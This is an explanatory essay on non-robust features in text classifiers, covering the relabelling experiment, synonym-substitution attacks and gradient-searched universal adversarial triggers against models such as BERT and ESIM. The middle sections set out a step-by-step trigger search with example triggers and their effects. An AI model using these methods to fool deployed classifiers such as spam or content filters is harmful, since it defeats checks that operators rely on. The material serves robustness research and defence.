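# Non-robust features in text classifiers: how they are found and what counts as evidence for them

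## What a non-robust feature is, in images and in text

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into fixed categories, such as positive or negative for film reviews, or spam or legitimate for emails. People label thousands of examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match those labels as often as possible. The classifier can end up relying on any pattern in the text that helps it match the labels, including patterns that a human reader would consider irrelevant.

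A non-robust feature is a pattern that helps a classifier predict the label but that an adversary can change without changing what the text means to a person. Suppose positive movie reviews use the word "film" slightly more often, and negative ones use "movie" slightly more often. The choice of word then weakly predicts whether a review is positive, but anyone can easily swap one word for the other. A classifier that relies on this choice becomes somewhat more accurate on ordinary reviews but also open to manipulation.

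The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a classifier errs although the correct label has not changed. In images, the alteration is usually a shift in pixel values too small to see. In text, the standard method is the word substitution attack. A program replaces words with near-synonyms, keeps the replacements that push the classifier towards a wrong answer, and stops when the classifier's answer changes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) reports that one such attack, TextFooler, fooled BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, and older convolutional and recurrent networks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) notes that other researchers have since used synonym attacks against search-ranking models.

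Most experiments on text classifiers draw on a handful of public datasets.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Single sentences and phrases from film reviews | Positive, negative |
| MR | Single sentences from film reviews, a smaller and older collection | Positive, negative |
| IMDB | Full-length film reviews by website users | Positive, negative |
| AG News | Headlines and openings of news stories | World, sport, business, science and technology |
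| SNLI | Pairs of sentences, the first a photo caption | The second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither |
| MNLI | Pairs of sentences from many kinds of speech and writing | The same three as SNLI |

### Usefulness, and usefulness under attack

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, supplied the definitions. Take a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input x into a number, scaled so that over the data it has mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if

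E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over the whole distribution that the data come from. The product is positive whenever the feature and the label have the same sign, so a useful feature is one that agrees with the label more than it disagrees.

Now an adversary may alter each input. The perturbation set Δ(x) contains every altered version of x that the adversary is allowed to use. For images, Ilyas and colleagues let it contain all pictures within a small distance ε of the original. The feature is robustly useful if the average stays positive when the adversary picks the worst version of each input:

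E[ min over x′ in Δ(x) of y · f(x′) ] > 0.

A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but non-robust.

To apply these formulas to the "film" example, suppose every review contains exactly one of the two words, and let f be +1 for "film" and −1 for "movie". If f agrees with the label in 60% of reviews, its usefulness is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An adversary who may swap synonyms can always put in the word that disagrees with the label, so the worst case is −1. A feature that measures the overall sentiment of the review and agrees with the label 80% of the time has a usefulness of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Synonym swaps leave it at 0.6, because replacing a word like "dreadful" with a synonym doesn't change the review's sentiment.

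Ordinary training does not screen out the weaker feature, because the loss it minimises depends on how well features predict the label, not on how fragile they are. For example, suppose a classifier adds up weighted features and reports the sign of the total. It uses the sentiment feature, which agrees with the label 80% of the time, and four word pairs like "film" and "movie", which each agree 60% of the time. If the five make their errors independently, the best weights are the log-odds: ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, for sentiment, and ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, for each pair. The four pairs together weigh 1.62, so they outvote sentiment only when all four disagree with it. On ordinary reviews, adding them raises accuracy from 80% to about 80.5%. But an adversary who can swap the words in all four pairs can outvote sentiment every time, which reduces accuracy under attack to zero, compared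 with 80% for sentiment alone. Real classifiers are far more complicated, but the example shows why weak features matter and why attacks on text tend to change several words.

To find words like "film" in a real dataset, researchers often use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log₂ [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ].

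If half the reviews are positive, and "film" appears in half of all reviews, and 60% of the reviews containing it are positive, the ratio is 0.30/0.25 = 1.2 and the PMI is about 0.26. PMI is known to be unreliable for rare words. A word that occurs in three reviews, all positive, has a ratio of 2 and a PMI of 1, the highest possible here, but a word unrelated to the label that occurs in three reviews has a one in four chance of appearing in only one class. Analysts therefore smooth the counts or ignore rare words. Even then, PMI describes only the dataset, not what a particular classifier has learned.

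### The relabelling experiment

The main evidence that non-robust features exist in real data comes from one experiment with images. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they chose a wrong class, altered the pixels very slightly until the classifier assigned the image to that class, and then relabelled the image to match. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

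They ran two versions of the experiment. When the target class was chosen at random for each picture, the new classifier got 63.3% of the normal test photographs right. When the target class followed a fixed rule, so that every dog was labeled "frog", for instance, it got 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the classifier got 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with the fixed rule, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

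The fixed rule makes this strong evidence. Every label in the training set contradicts what a person can see in the picture. Pictures of dogs are labeled "frog", for example, so a classifier that learned from visible content would call test dogs frogs and score close to zero. Only the faint alteration linked the label "frog" to real frogs. Because the test photographs were unaltered, the same faint patterns must already be present in ordinary pictures of frogs. If the alteration had only exploited a quirk of the first classifier, training on it could not have helped the second classifier recognize real frogs.

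The random version is weaker evidence for non-robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that when the labels are initially unrelated to the pictures, even a tiny push on a robust feature creates a correlation that a new model can learn. He trained a linear model on each dataset using only features he could prove robust. Test accuracy was 23.5% for the model trained on the random version and 6.8%, below chance, for the one trained on the fixed version. So robust features may explain part of the 63.3%, but they don't explain the 43.7%.

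Ilyas and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment. They built a training set that keeps, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained classifier, meaning one trained on worst-case altered pictures. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier with some resistance to attack, which suggests that part of the weakness comes from the data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and found that the resistance was limited. Under a weak attack (3 steps on the 255-step pixel scale), accuracy was 42.2%, against 3.7% for a standard model. At 8 steps it was 2.0%, against 61.6% for the adversarially trained model. They traced this gap to non-robust features that return during ordinary training. Their repeat of the relabelling experiment gave accuracies of 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for the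 fixed rule.

### Features or bugs

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), the commenters reproduced many of the results and had no failed replications, but they disputed the interpretation.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that exploit the blind spots of one network and carry no feature for a model to learn. He attacked one classifier while requiring ten others, trained on the same task from different random starts, to keep giving the correct answer. The attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time and a newly trained classifier 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% on the new classifier for a standard attack of the same strength. When he repeated the fixed-rule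 relabelling experiment with his own examples, the resulting model classified 2.5% of normal test pictures correctly, compared with 23.7% for standard examples.

Nakkiran also considers the definition vacuous. For any robust feature, there is a second function that agrees with it on all natural data but gives the opposite output at points very close to those data. By the formulas above, this second function is useful and non-robust, yet it reveals nothing about the data. Ilyas and colleagues concede a related point, that their formalism admits a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. They answer that the experiment is stricter than the definition, because flipping the useless part of such a mixture would not have produced a classifier that works on normal pictures. This seems right, and it means that their argument depends more on the experiment than on the formulas.

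Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the alterations were needed. Wallace trained a classifier briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, ran it on the 50,000 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. On this account, the relabelling experiment is a form of distillation, in which the first model's labels carry information about what it learned, and the second model learns it from them.

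Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had such leakage in mind. A half-trained model might call a horse on grass a frog because frogs tend to appear on green, and a second model can learn "green means frog" from the mistake. They added that Nakkiran's examples are also consistent with the first model's answers, yet a second model learns nothing from them, so consistency alone cannot explain the result. The two set-ups also differ in that Wallace's labels depend on the content of each picture, while the fixed rule uses only the true class. Under the fixed rule, whatever the second model learned about real frogs therefore had to come from the altered pixels.

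Engstrom and colleagues also clarified that their title meant only that many adversarial examples exploit useful features, not that all do, and that removing bugs will therefore not remove the problem. In January 2026, Crawford and colleagues tried to measure the proportion. They trained four extra copies of the attacked classifier from different random starts and measured how much the copies' average output changed between the original picture and the altered one. They divided this change by the typical difference between normal pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the copies' output changed about as much as it would for a real change of class. A score near 0 means that the alteration fooled only the attacked model, which they call an adversarial bug. On CIFAR-10, with the weakest attack (1 step out of 255), 64.3% of successful examples scored below 0.1. The share was 39.6%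 at 3 steps, 14.5% at 5 steps, and 0.2% at 8 steps. Both kinds of example therefore exist, and their proportions depend on how much the adversary may change the picture. The score assumes that copies of a network learn the same features, so an example that exploits a useful feature found only by the attacked model would count as a bug.

Researchers also disagree about how far non-robust features deserve to be called useful. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that these features lose most of their usefulness in models that learn without labels, for instance by filling in masked parts of a picture. They regard non-robust features as shortcuts specific to supervised training. The title of Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, indicates another exception. *Adversarial Examples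 Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on how networks pack many features into few dimensions.

The finding also extends to medical images. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (April 2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues ran the relabelling experiment on five sets of them. Models trained only on relabelled images reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%. The experiment used random targets, so Goh's objection applies and some of that accuracy may come from robust features.

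### What changes in text

*Evasion Attacks* (2026) observes that text is discrete, constrained by meaning and very sensitive to tokenisation, the step that cuts a text into the units a model processes. Every edit is a visible change, such as replacing "film" with another word. The adversary's limit therefore has to be a rule about which replacements preserve the meaning, rather than a number of pixel steps as in images.

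*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) defines an adversarial example as an altered input x′ that the classifier gets wrong and for which d(x, x′) stays below a threshold, where d is a measure of difference that the researcher chooses. That choice is easy for one of the paper's tasks, recognising gene sequences, because the genetic code specifies exactly which substitutions leave the resulting protein unchanged. Using only those substitutions, the attack cut a recurrent network's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9%.

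No such code exists for language. Kuleshov and colleagues required that the average word vector of the text move only a little and that a language model assign the new version about the same probability as the old one. Within these limits they changed about a tenth of the words in Yelp reviews, and a recurrent network's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 33.2%. Random replacements left it at 94.5%, so the drop depended on which replacements were chosen. In one of their spam messages, "application" became "petition", "accepted" became "recognized" and "loan" became "borrower". The message still reads as spam, though no native speaker would have written it. Researchers disagree about whether such edits keep the meaning. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), volunteers' answers matched the original sentiment 92.3% of the time. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues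 (2021) judged that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning.

Robustness is always relative to the set of allowed perturbations. If a synonym list wrongly allows "good" to become "bad", the sentiment feature fails the worst-case test as badly as "film" does, because of an error in the list. Researchers therefore have to confirm that the edits preserve the label before they call a text feature non-robust.

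Kuleshov and colleagues also proposed a cause of adversarial examples that is specific to discrete data. A language has so many words that in any finite training set many of them will correlate with a label by chance, as the rare word with a PMI of 1 did above. An attacker can use these words as replacements. Such a word is not useful in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, because they define usefulness as an average over the whole distribution and the correlation would vanish in fresh data, so it counts as a bug. Unlike Nakkiran's blind spots, however, the correlation is present in the training set, and every model trained on that set can learn it. An attack that transfers between two such models may therefore exploit either a real regularity of the language or a shared accident of sampling, and distinguishing the two requires new text.

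Nobody appears to have published the relabelling experiment on text, and part of the reason may be that the result would be hard to interpret. If some of the edits turned a positive review into a negative one, the new label would be correct for those reviews, and the second model would learn ordinary sentiment from them. With two classes and a fixed rule, even a moderate share of such cases could undermine the reasoning that makes the image result convincing. Pretrained models add another difficulty. Mouton and colleagues avoided pretrained weights because these would have brought in features learned elsewhere, and BERT and its successors have already learned a great deal about which words are positive and which are not. A clean version of the experiment would need a classifier trained from scratch and human checks on every edited text, or at least on a large sample.

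### Shortcuts

Shortcuts and non-robust features overlap, and people often use the terms interchangeably, but their definitions differ. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task. Whether a feature is non-robust depends instead on what an adversary is allowed to do to the input.

Suppose reviews naming a certain director are mostly positive. A classifier that relies on the name is taking a shortcut, because the task is to judge what the reviewer thought. But the name has no synonym, so an adversary that can only swap synonyms cannot change it, and the feature is robust. If the adversary can replace one director's name with another, the same feature becomes non-robust, even though the classifier and the data have not changed.

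Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, distinguish non-robust features that respond to stray artefacts of a dataset from those that respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They trained classifiers on pictures relabelled under the random rule, so that mainly non-robust features were useful, and tested them on pictures reconstructed to contain only robust features. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was between 21% and 23% across four degrees of robustness, where chance is 10%. Under the stricter fixed rule it was only slightly above chance, at 11% to 14%, but on a nine-class version of ImageNet it was 22% to 24%, where chance is 11%. Some non-robust features are therefore tied to the same content that people use. A plausible example in text is the word "moving" in a film review. The word is a fair sign of approval,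 but replacing it with "sentimental" may change a classifier's prediction even when the review's overall verdict is still clear to readers.

### Five claims to prove

When a study reports that a classifier depends on a non-robust feature, it can be making as many as five claims, and evidence for one is rarely evidence for the others.

1. The feature is predictive. It correlates with the label in texts outside the training set. Counting is enough to establish this, and no classifier need be involved.
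2. The classifier relies on it. Its output changes because the feature changes. A classifier can ignore "film" altogether if other words carry the same information, so the test is to change the feature, hold everything else fixed and measure the output.
3. The feature is fragile under label-preserving edits. In the worst case that the perturbation set allows, its correlation with the label disappears or reverses. This needs a stated perturbation set and people to confirm that its edits leave the label alone.
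4. The attack exploits it. Successful adversarial examples work by changing this feature. A classifier may well rely on "film" while the attack that defeats it goes through rare words it has hardly ever seen.
5. A person would not use it. This is a claim about readers, and only readers can settle it. Perception is not the issue, since everyone can see the word "film". Even for pictures the line is blurred: *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people, asked to guess what label a computer had given to adversarial images, did better than chance on most of them.

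The relabelling experiment has been so influential because it bears on all five claims at once, but it does so for a set of patterns that nobody can name. With text, a researcher can point to the suspected word but then has to establish each claim separately.

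## One-word triggers found with gradients

Gradients greatly reduce the computation needed to find the words that a classifier reacts to, because one calculation roughly estimates the effect of every word in the vocabulary. Testing each word directly, by adding it to every test sentence, would take 90 million runs for 30,000 words and 3,000 sentences. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to find triggers, which are words or short sequences that push many different inputs towards one prediction when added to them.

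### Estimating the effect of a word swap

A neural classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The loss measures how far the classifier's output is from a given label. An attacker picks a wrong label and looks for words that lower the loss for that label. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the current word's embedding.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, turned the gradient into an estimate for whole swaps. If the current word has embedding e and a candidate has embedding e′, then

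change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient at e, and the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. Ebrahimi and colleagues looked for the swap that most raised the loss for the correct label. Wallace and colleagues used the same estimate to lower the loss for a wrong one.

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, the current word is at (0, 0), and the gradient of the target loss is (2, −1). For a candidate at (−1, 1), the estimated change in the loss is 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −3. For a candidate at (0.5, 0.5), it is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = +0.5. The attacker prefers the first. Getting the gradient takes one forward pass, which runs the network on the text, and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives. After that, scoring another word takes only a few multiplications.

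The estimate assumes that the loss is nearly linear between one word and another. But a gradient describes the loss only near a point, and words can be far apart. Suppose the true loss also contains a curved term, equal to 1.5 times the squared distance from the current word. The candidate at (−1, 1) has a squared distance of 2, so its real effect is −3 + 3 = 0. A third candidate at (−0.5, 0.5) has an estimated effect of only −1.5 but a real effect of −1.5 + 0.75 = −0.75, which makes it the better choice. The formula tends to favour distant words because the estimate grows in proportion to the distance, but the linear assumption is least safe for those words.

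Wallace and colleagues therefore used the estimate only to draw up a shortlist. They ran the classifier on each shortlisted word and kept the one with the lowest actual loss. They found that longer shortlists greatly improved the results. This check catches words that the estimate overrates, but it can't recover a trigger that the estimate ranked too low to be shortlisted, so a failed search is weak evidence that no trigger exists.

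HotFlip worked best on single characters. On AG News it fooled a character-level classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when the classifier had to give the wrong answer with 90% confidence. People could still understand the altered texts, and their median accuracy at naming the topic fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%. Swapping whole words was harder, because a swap such as "good" to "bad" changes the correct label. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the two words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they left function words alone. Under these rules they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the film-review sentences that the classifier had got right. In one of them, changing "good" to "terrific" in a remark about a film's name made the classifier label a hostile review as positive.

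### The trigger search

Wallace and colleagues added words to a text and left the original words in place. Their search works as follows.

1. Choose the target label and the length of the trigger. Fill every position with "the", and put the trigger in front of every text in a batch.
2. Run the classifier on the batch and compute the gradient of the target loss at each trigger word, averaged over all the texts.
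3. Score every word in the vocabulary with the HotFlip formula, and shortlist the best 20 for film reviews or the best 40 for SNLI.
4. Put each shortlisted word into the trigger, run the classifier again, and keep the word with the lowest actual loss. Go through the positions from left to right.
5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger settles, then measure its effect on test data that played no part in the search.

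The averaging in step 2 makes the trigger universal, since a word that helps the attack on one text and hinders it on another gets a score near zero. It also makes the gradient more reliable. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* that the gradient for a single text can mislead, because a network's output may jump after a tiny change to its input. Instead of averaging over a batch of texts, they averaged over ten artificial variants of one text, and one version of their method borrowed from integrated gradients, an attribution method. On SST-2, 16 of their 21 trigger words matched those found with a full batch.

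This experiment addresses reliance more directly than the other four claims a study of non-robust features can make, because only the added word changes.

### Results on sentence pairs and film reviews

In SNLI, the premise is a photo caption and the hypothesis is a second sentence. The labels are entailment (the hypothesis follows), contradiction, and neutral (neither). Wallace and colleagues placed one word before the hypothesis. They searched for this word with two networks, ESIM and DA, and kept a third out of the search, a version of DA that uses ELMo word embeddings instead.

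| Correct label | Word added | ESIM accuracy | DA accuracy | DA-ELMo accuracy (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | (no addition) | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Entailment | never | 0.50% | 1.07% | 0.15% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neutral | (no addition) | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
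| Neutral | sleeping | 6.1% | 15.8% | 28.9% |
| Contradiction | (no addition) | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

With "nobody" in front of the hypothesis, DA labelled 99.4% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. The held-out network failed almost as often, which suggests that the failure comes from something all three networks learned from the same data.

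Accuracy on contradictions fell much less, by an average of 8, 18 and 19 percentage points on the three networks. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the networks rely on word overlap between premise and hypothesis to predict entailment, and a fixed word cannot create that overlap for every pair. This would explain why so few contradictions became entailments. It does not explain why so few became neutral (only 29% for DA when "joyously" was added). Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, propose that many contradictions already contain words strongly associated with that label, which outweigh the added word. Another, simpler reason may be that adding a detail to a false statement usually leaves it false, so "contradiction" is still the correct label.

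However, this resistance depends on the trigger's length. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) repeated the search with eight words and cut ESIM's accuracy on contradictions from 79.8% to 23.0%. Their trigger included "human", "humans" and "objects", the kind of generic words people often use when writing entailed hypotheses.

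Wallace and colleagues used three-word triggers to attack a recurrent network on film reviews from SST-2. "Zoning tapping fiennes" lowered the network's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. On positive reviews, a one-word trigger lowered accuracy to 46%, and a ten-word trigger lowered it to 13%.

The words in the first of these triggers are rare. Song and colleagues calculated that they have an average frequency of 14 in the dataset, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews. Rare words are good candidates for the chance correlations that Kuleshov and colleagues described, though only new reviews could show whether "fiennes", an actor's surname, really is more common in negative reviews.

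### The link to dataset artifacts

The explanation is more definite for SNLI. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker saw a caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that the workers' habits left clues to the label, which they call annotation artifacts. To contradict a caption, workers often added a negation or wrote that someone was sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. They also wrote about cats, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. A simple classifier that used only the hypothesis got 67.0% of the labels right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. Without these artifacts, the hypothesis alone should reveal little about the label, because the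 label describes how the two sentences relate.

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by their PMI with each label, after adding 100 to every count so that rare words would not dominate the list. Wallace and colleagues then looked up their triggers in the same kind of ranking. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction. Of the 30 triggers they list, 23 were above the 95th percentile for the label they pushed towards. Five of the seven exceptions, such as "conspicuous" at the 22nd percentile, were triggers towards entailment, and triggers in that direction were largely unsuccessful.

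They also ran the test in reverse, choosing words by PMI alone and then trying them as triggers. DA's accuracy on entailment pairs fell to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". This is better evidence than the percentiles because they predicted the classifier's behaviour from word counts, without access to the classifier. But the paper gives results for only these three words, so it doesn't show how many high-PMI words would fail as triggers.

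A classifier can react strongly to an inserted word that contributes little to its ordinary accuracy, because the word rarely appears in normal data. "Nobody" occurs in about 0.1% of the contradictory hypotheses. If it occurred nowhere else and the three labels were equally common, its usefulness for telling contradictions from the rest would be about 0.024 by the formula of Ilyas and colleagues, compared with 0.2 for "film" in the previous section's example. A classifier that ignored "nobody" would score almost the same on normal test data.

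For ordinary text, a comparison by Gururangan and colleagues gives better evidence that classifiers rely on artifacts. They split the test set by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had been right. ESIM scored 92.6% on the pairs that classifier got right and 71.3% on the pairs it got wrong. Artifacts probably account for much of the gap, but some pairs in the second group may simply be harder.

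### Triggers from the model alone and from the data alone

If a trigger reflects a correlation that the classifier has learned, researchers should be able to recover it from the trained network without the data. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) did this in *MINIMAL*. They started from strings of "the" and changed the words until the classifier was highly confident in a given label, then ran the trigger search on these artificial texts instead of real ones. For SNLI, the search again found "nobody", which cut ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to 0.06%. The search therefore doesn't require real sentences, and the association between "nobody" and contradiction must be in the network's weights.

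Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, instead mined triggers from the training data alone. Their classifier, a version of BERT for legal text, flags unfair clauses in the terms of service of online platforms. Only about one clause in ten is unfair, and PMI again tended to pick very rare words, so the researchers also used local mutual information (LMI), which weights PMI by how often the word and the label occur together. Inserting the eight words with the highest LMI for "fair" reduced accuracy on unfair clauses from 80% to around 60%, while the eight words with the highest PMI reduced it only to around 76%. An eight-token trigger found with gradients reduced accuracy on unfair clauses to 16.9%.

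Words chosen by counts did roughly a third of the damage of the gradient search. The rest could come from combinations of words, associations the network learned before it was trained on legal clauses, or the network's own blind spots. For SNLI, by contrast, single words chosen by PMI did nearly as much damage as the optimised ones. In Wallace and colleagues' attacks on question-answering systems, triggers built from high-PMI words worked only slightly better than inserting the desired answer alone.

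Pretrained embeddings can be another source of vulnerability. Li and colleagues found that, among several small classifiers, the triggers for convolutional and recurrent networks tended to be words with high PMI, but this tendency was weaker for self-attention networks. Triggers fooled a self-attention network on 43% of SST-2 examples when it had no pretrained embeddings, and on all of them when it used either of two standard sets. The training data were the same in each case, so artifacts in those data cannot explain the increase.

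### Whether the trigger changes the correct label

These experiments show that classifiers changed their answers, but for some triggers, it is doubtful that the correct label stayed the same. In an example from Verma and Agarwal, the caption describes a woman buying food from a street vendor, and the hypothesis is that a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside. If "nobody" is added to the front of the hypothesis, a reader might ignore the stray word or take the sentence as a garbled denial. If the reader takes it as a denial, "contradiction" is the correct label. The triggers "never" and "no" have the same problem.

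"Championship" is harder to explain in this way, because it does not negate anything. DA answered "neutral" for 98.4% of the entailment pairs with this word in front. A generous reader could perhaps take it as an extra detail, as in "championship dogs", and a detail that the caption does not support makes a hypothesis neutral. "Tv" is a clearer case, because it has a high PMI with contradiction, but putting it in front of a true sentence about a street vendor does not make the sentence false on any natural reading.

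Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, tested how much a trigger's effect depends on changing the claim's meaning. Their classifier decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They ran the one-word search for each of the six possible changes from one label to another and examined the three best triggers for each. Eight of the 18 were negation words such as "nothing" and "nowhere". On supported claims, the ten best triggers for changing the label to "refutes" lowered the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.938 to 0.060.

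They then added a second term to the search, which penalised words that changed the claim's meaning according to a separate similarity model. Only one of the 18 best triggers was now a negation word, and the score on supported claims fell only to 0.702. The most dramatic result was therefore probably due largely to triggers that had made "refutes" the right answer. The new score varied widely between triggers, with a standard deviation of 0.237, so some words still lowered it substantially. The similarity model also only approximates readers' judgement, and it may have excluded some words that people would have said left the meaning unchanged.

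Making triggers sound more natural can make this problem worse. Song and colleagues used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. They used the gradient of the classifier's loss to adjust those numbers, staying close to the starting point so that the phrases remained fluent. After 256 searches, they chose the trigger that best balanced damage and fluency. "The accident forced the empty windows shut down" lowered accuracy on positive film reviews from 89.0% to 27.0%. On SNLI, "some black women taking the photo last month" lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.8% to zero.

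Raters judged 44% of the texts with these triggers to be natural, compared with 23% for triggers from the original method and 83% for unaltered text. Song and colleagues did not ask the raters whether the correct label had changed. A readable trigger can change the label because it adds a claim to the text, whereas readers can ignore "zoning tapping fiennes" as noise. If a trigger about black women taking a photo last month is added to the start of a hypothesis, and the caption does not mention this, the hypothesis no longer follows from the caption. A classifier that stops answering "entailment" is then arguably right.

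For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues used a published lexicon to ban sentiment words from the search, because otherwise it could return a trigger like "amazing" for negative reviews. This is sensible, but it builds a human judgement into the method, so the result that triggers are not sentiment words follows partly from the ban. A lexicon is also an imperfect filter. Singla and colleagues say that they removed the words in the same lexicon, yet one of their triggers is "useless endurance useless". Song and colleagues also used it, and their triggers still mention an accident and empty windows.

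### Random words as a control

If any word could damage the classifier, the triggers would not be evidence about particular features. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) at first seems to show something close to this. Its "random" trigger cut accuracy on positive film reviews from 91.0% to 11.3%, and its optimised trigger cut it to 8.6%. On SNLI entailment pairs, accuracy fell to 0.6% with the random word "sisters" and to 0.12% with the optimised word "mars".

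The random triggers still came from a search, though one without gradients. Arockiaraj and colleagues drew words at random from the vocabulary, measured the loss with each in place, and selected triggers based on that loss. If 3% of all words work as triggers, a random sample of 100 words has a 95% chance of containing at least one, and the selection step will find it. The comparison shows that gradients are useful but not necessary for finding triggers and that effective words are fairly common, but it doesn't show that a typical word is harmful.

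It also shows what the search finds when it is allowed to use sentiment words. The random trigger for positive reviews was "pointless sooooo lifeless", and the optimised one was "sucks lifeless lifeless". These are ordinary expressions of contempt, so a classifier that reacts to them is using the feature people would want it to use.

As a control, Verma and Agarwal took words from the SNLI vocabulary, without selecting them by their effect, and placed them before the hypotheses. They compared these words with triggers they had found using ESIM, and tested both on ELECTRA-small, a compact model related to BERT.

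| Correct label | Accuracy with no added word | With random words | With optimised triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.2% | 71.2% | 25.8% |
| Neutral | 86.7% | 84.0% | 25.8% |
| Contradiction | 91.1% | 91.6% | 83.6% |

For entailment pairs, adding a random word lowers accuracy by 19 points, and the choice of word accounts for a further 45-point drop. The classifier labeled most of the entailment pairs it got wrong after a random word was added as neutral, as one would expect if it treated the extra word as an unsupported detail. Random words had almost no effect on neutral pairs, so nearly all of the drop there depends on which word the attacker adds.

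### Retraining on the triggers

Verma and Agarwal then tried to remove the weakness by training ELECTRA-small further on 6,000 SNLI examples. Half of the examples had a trigger in front of the hypothesis, and all kept their original labels. Accuracy on pairs with triggers rose from 25.8% to 90.1% for entailment and from 25.8% to 87.5% for neutral. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell by one or two points for those two labels and stayed about the same for contradiction.

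They conclude that the model had unlearned the spurious correlations. However, they tested the retrained model only on the kind of trigger used in retraining, so the result supports a narrower claim. The model could have stopped treating "nobody" as a sign of contradiction, or it could have learned to ignore an out-of-place first word while still reacting to "nobody" in the middle of a sentence. Moving the triggers to another position, or running a new search against the retrained model, would help distinguish these explanations.

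Arockiaraj and colleagues kept searching for new triggers, alternating between attack and retraining for 100 rounds on film reviews. Accuracy on negative reviews under attack rose from 3.0% to 48.8%. About half the attacks still succeeded, which suggests that a classifier has many more triggers than one round of retraining removes. But complete resistance would be a strange goal for this dataset, because the best trigger for negative reviews before retraining was "vividly thought-provoking captivating", and a classifier that never reacted to it would have learned to ignore praise.

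## Ranking words by deleting them

Computing a gradient requires access to a network's weights. An attacker who can only submit texts and read the returned probabilities can measure a word's influence by deleting it and running the classifier again. The leave-one-out score is the drop in the probability of the label that the classifier first gave:

score(wᵢ) = P(y | x) − P(y | x without wᵢ),

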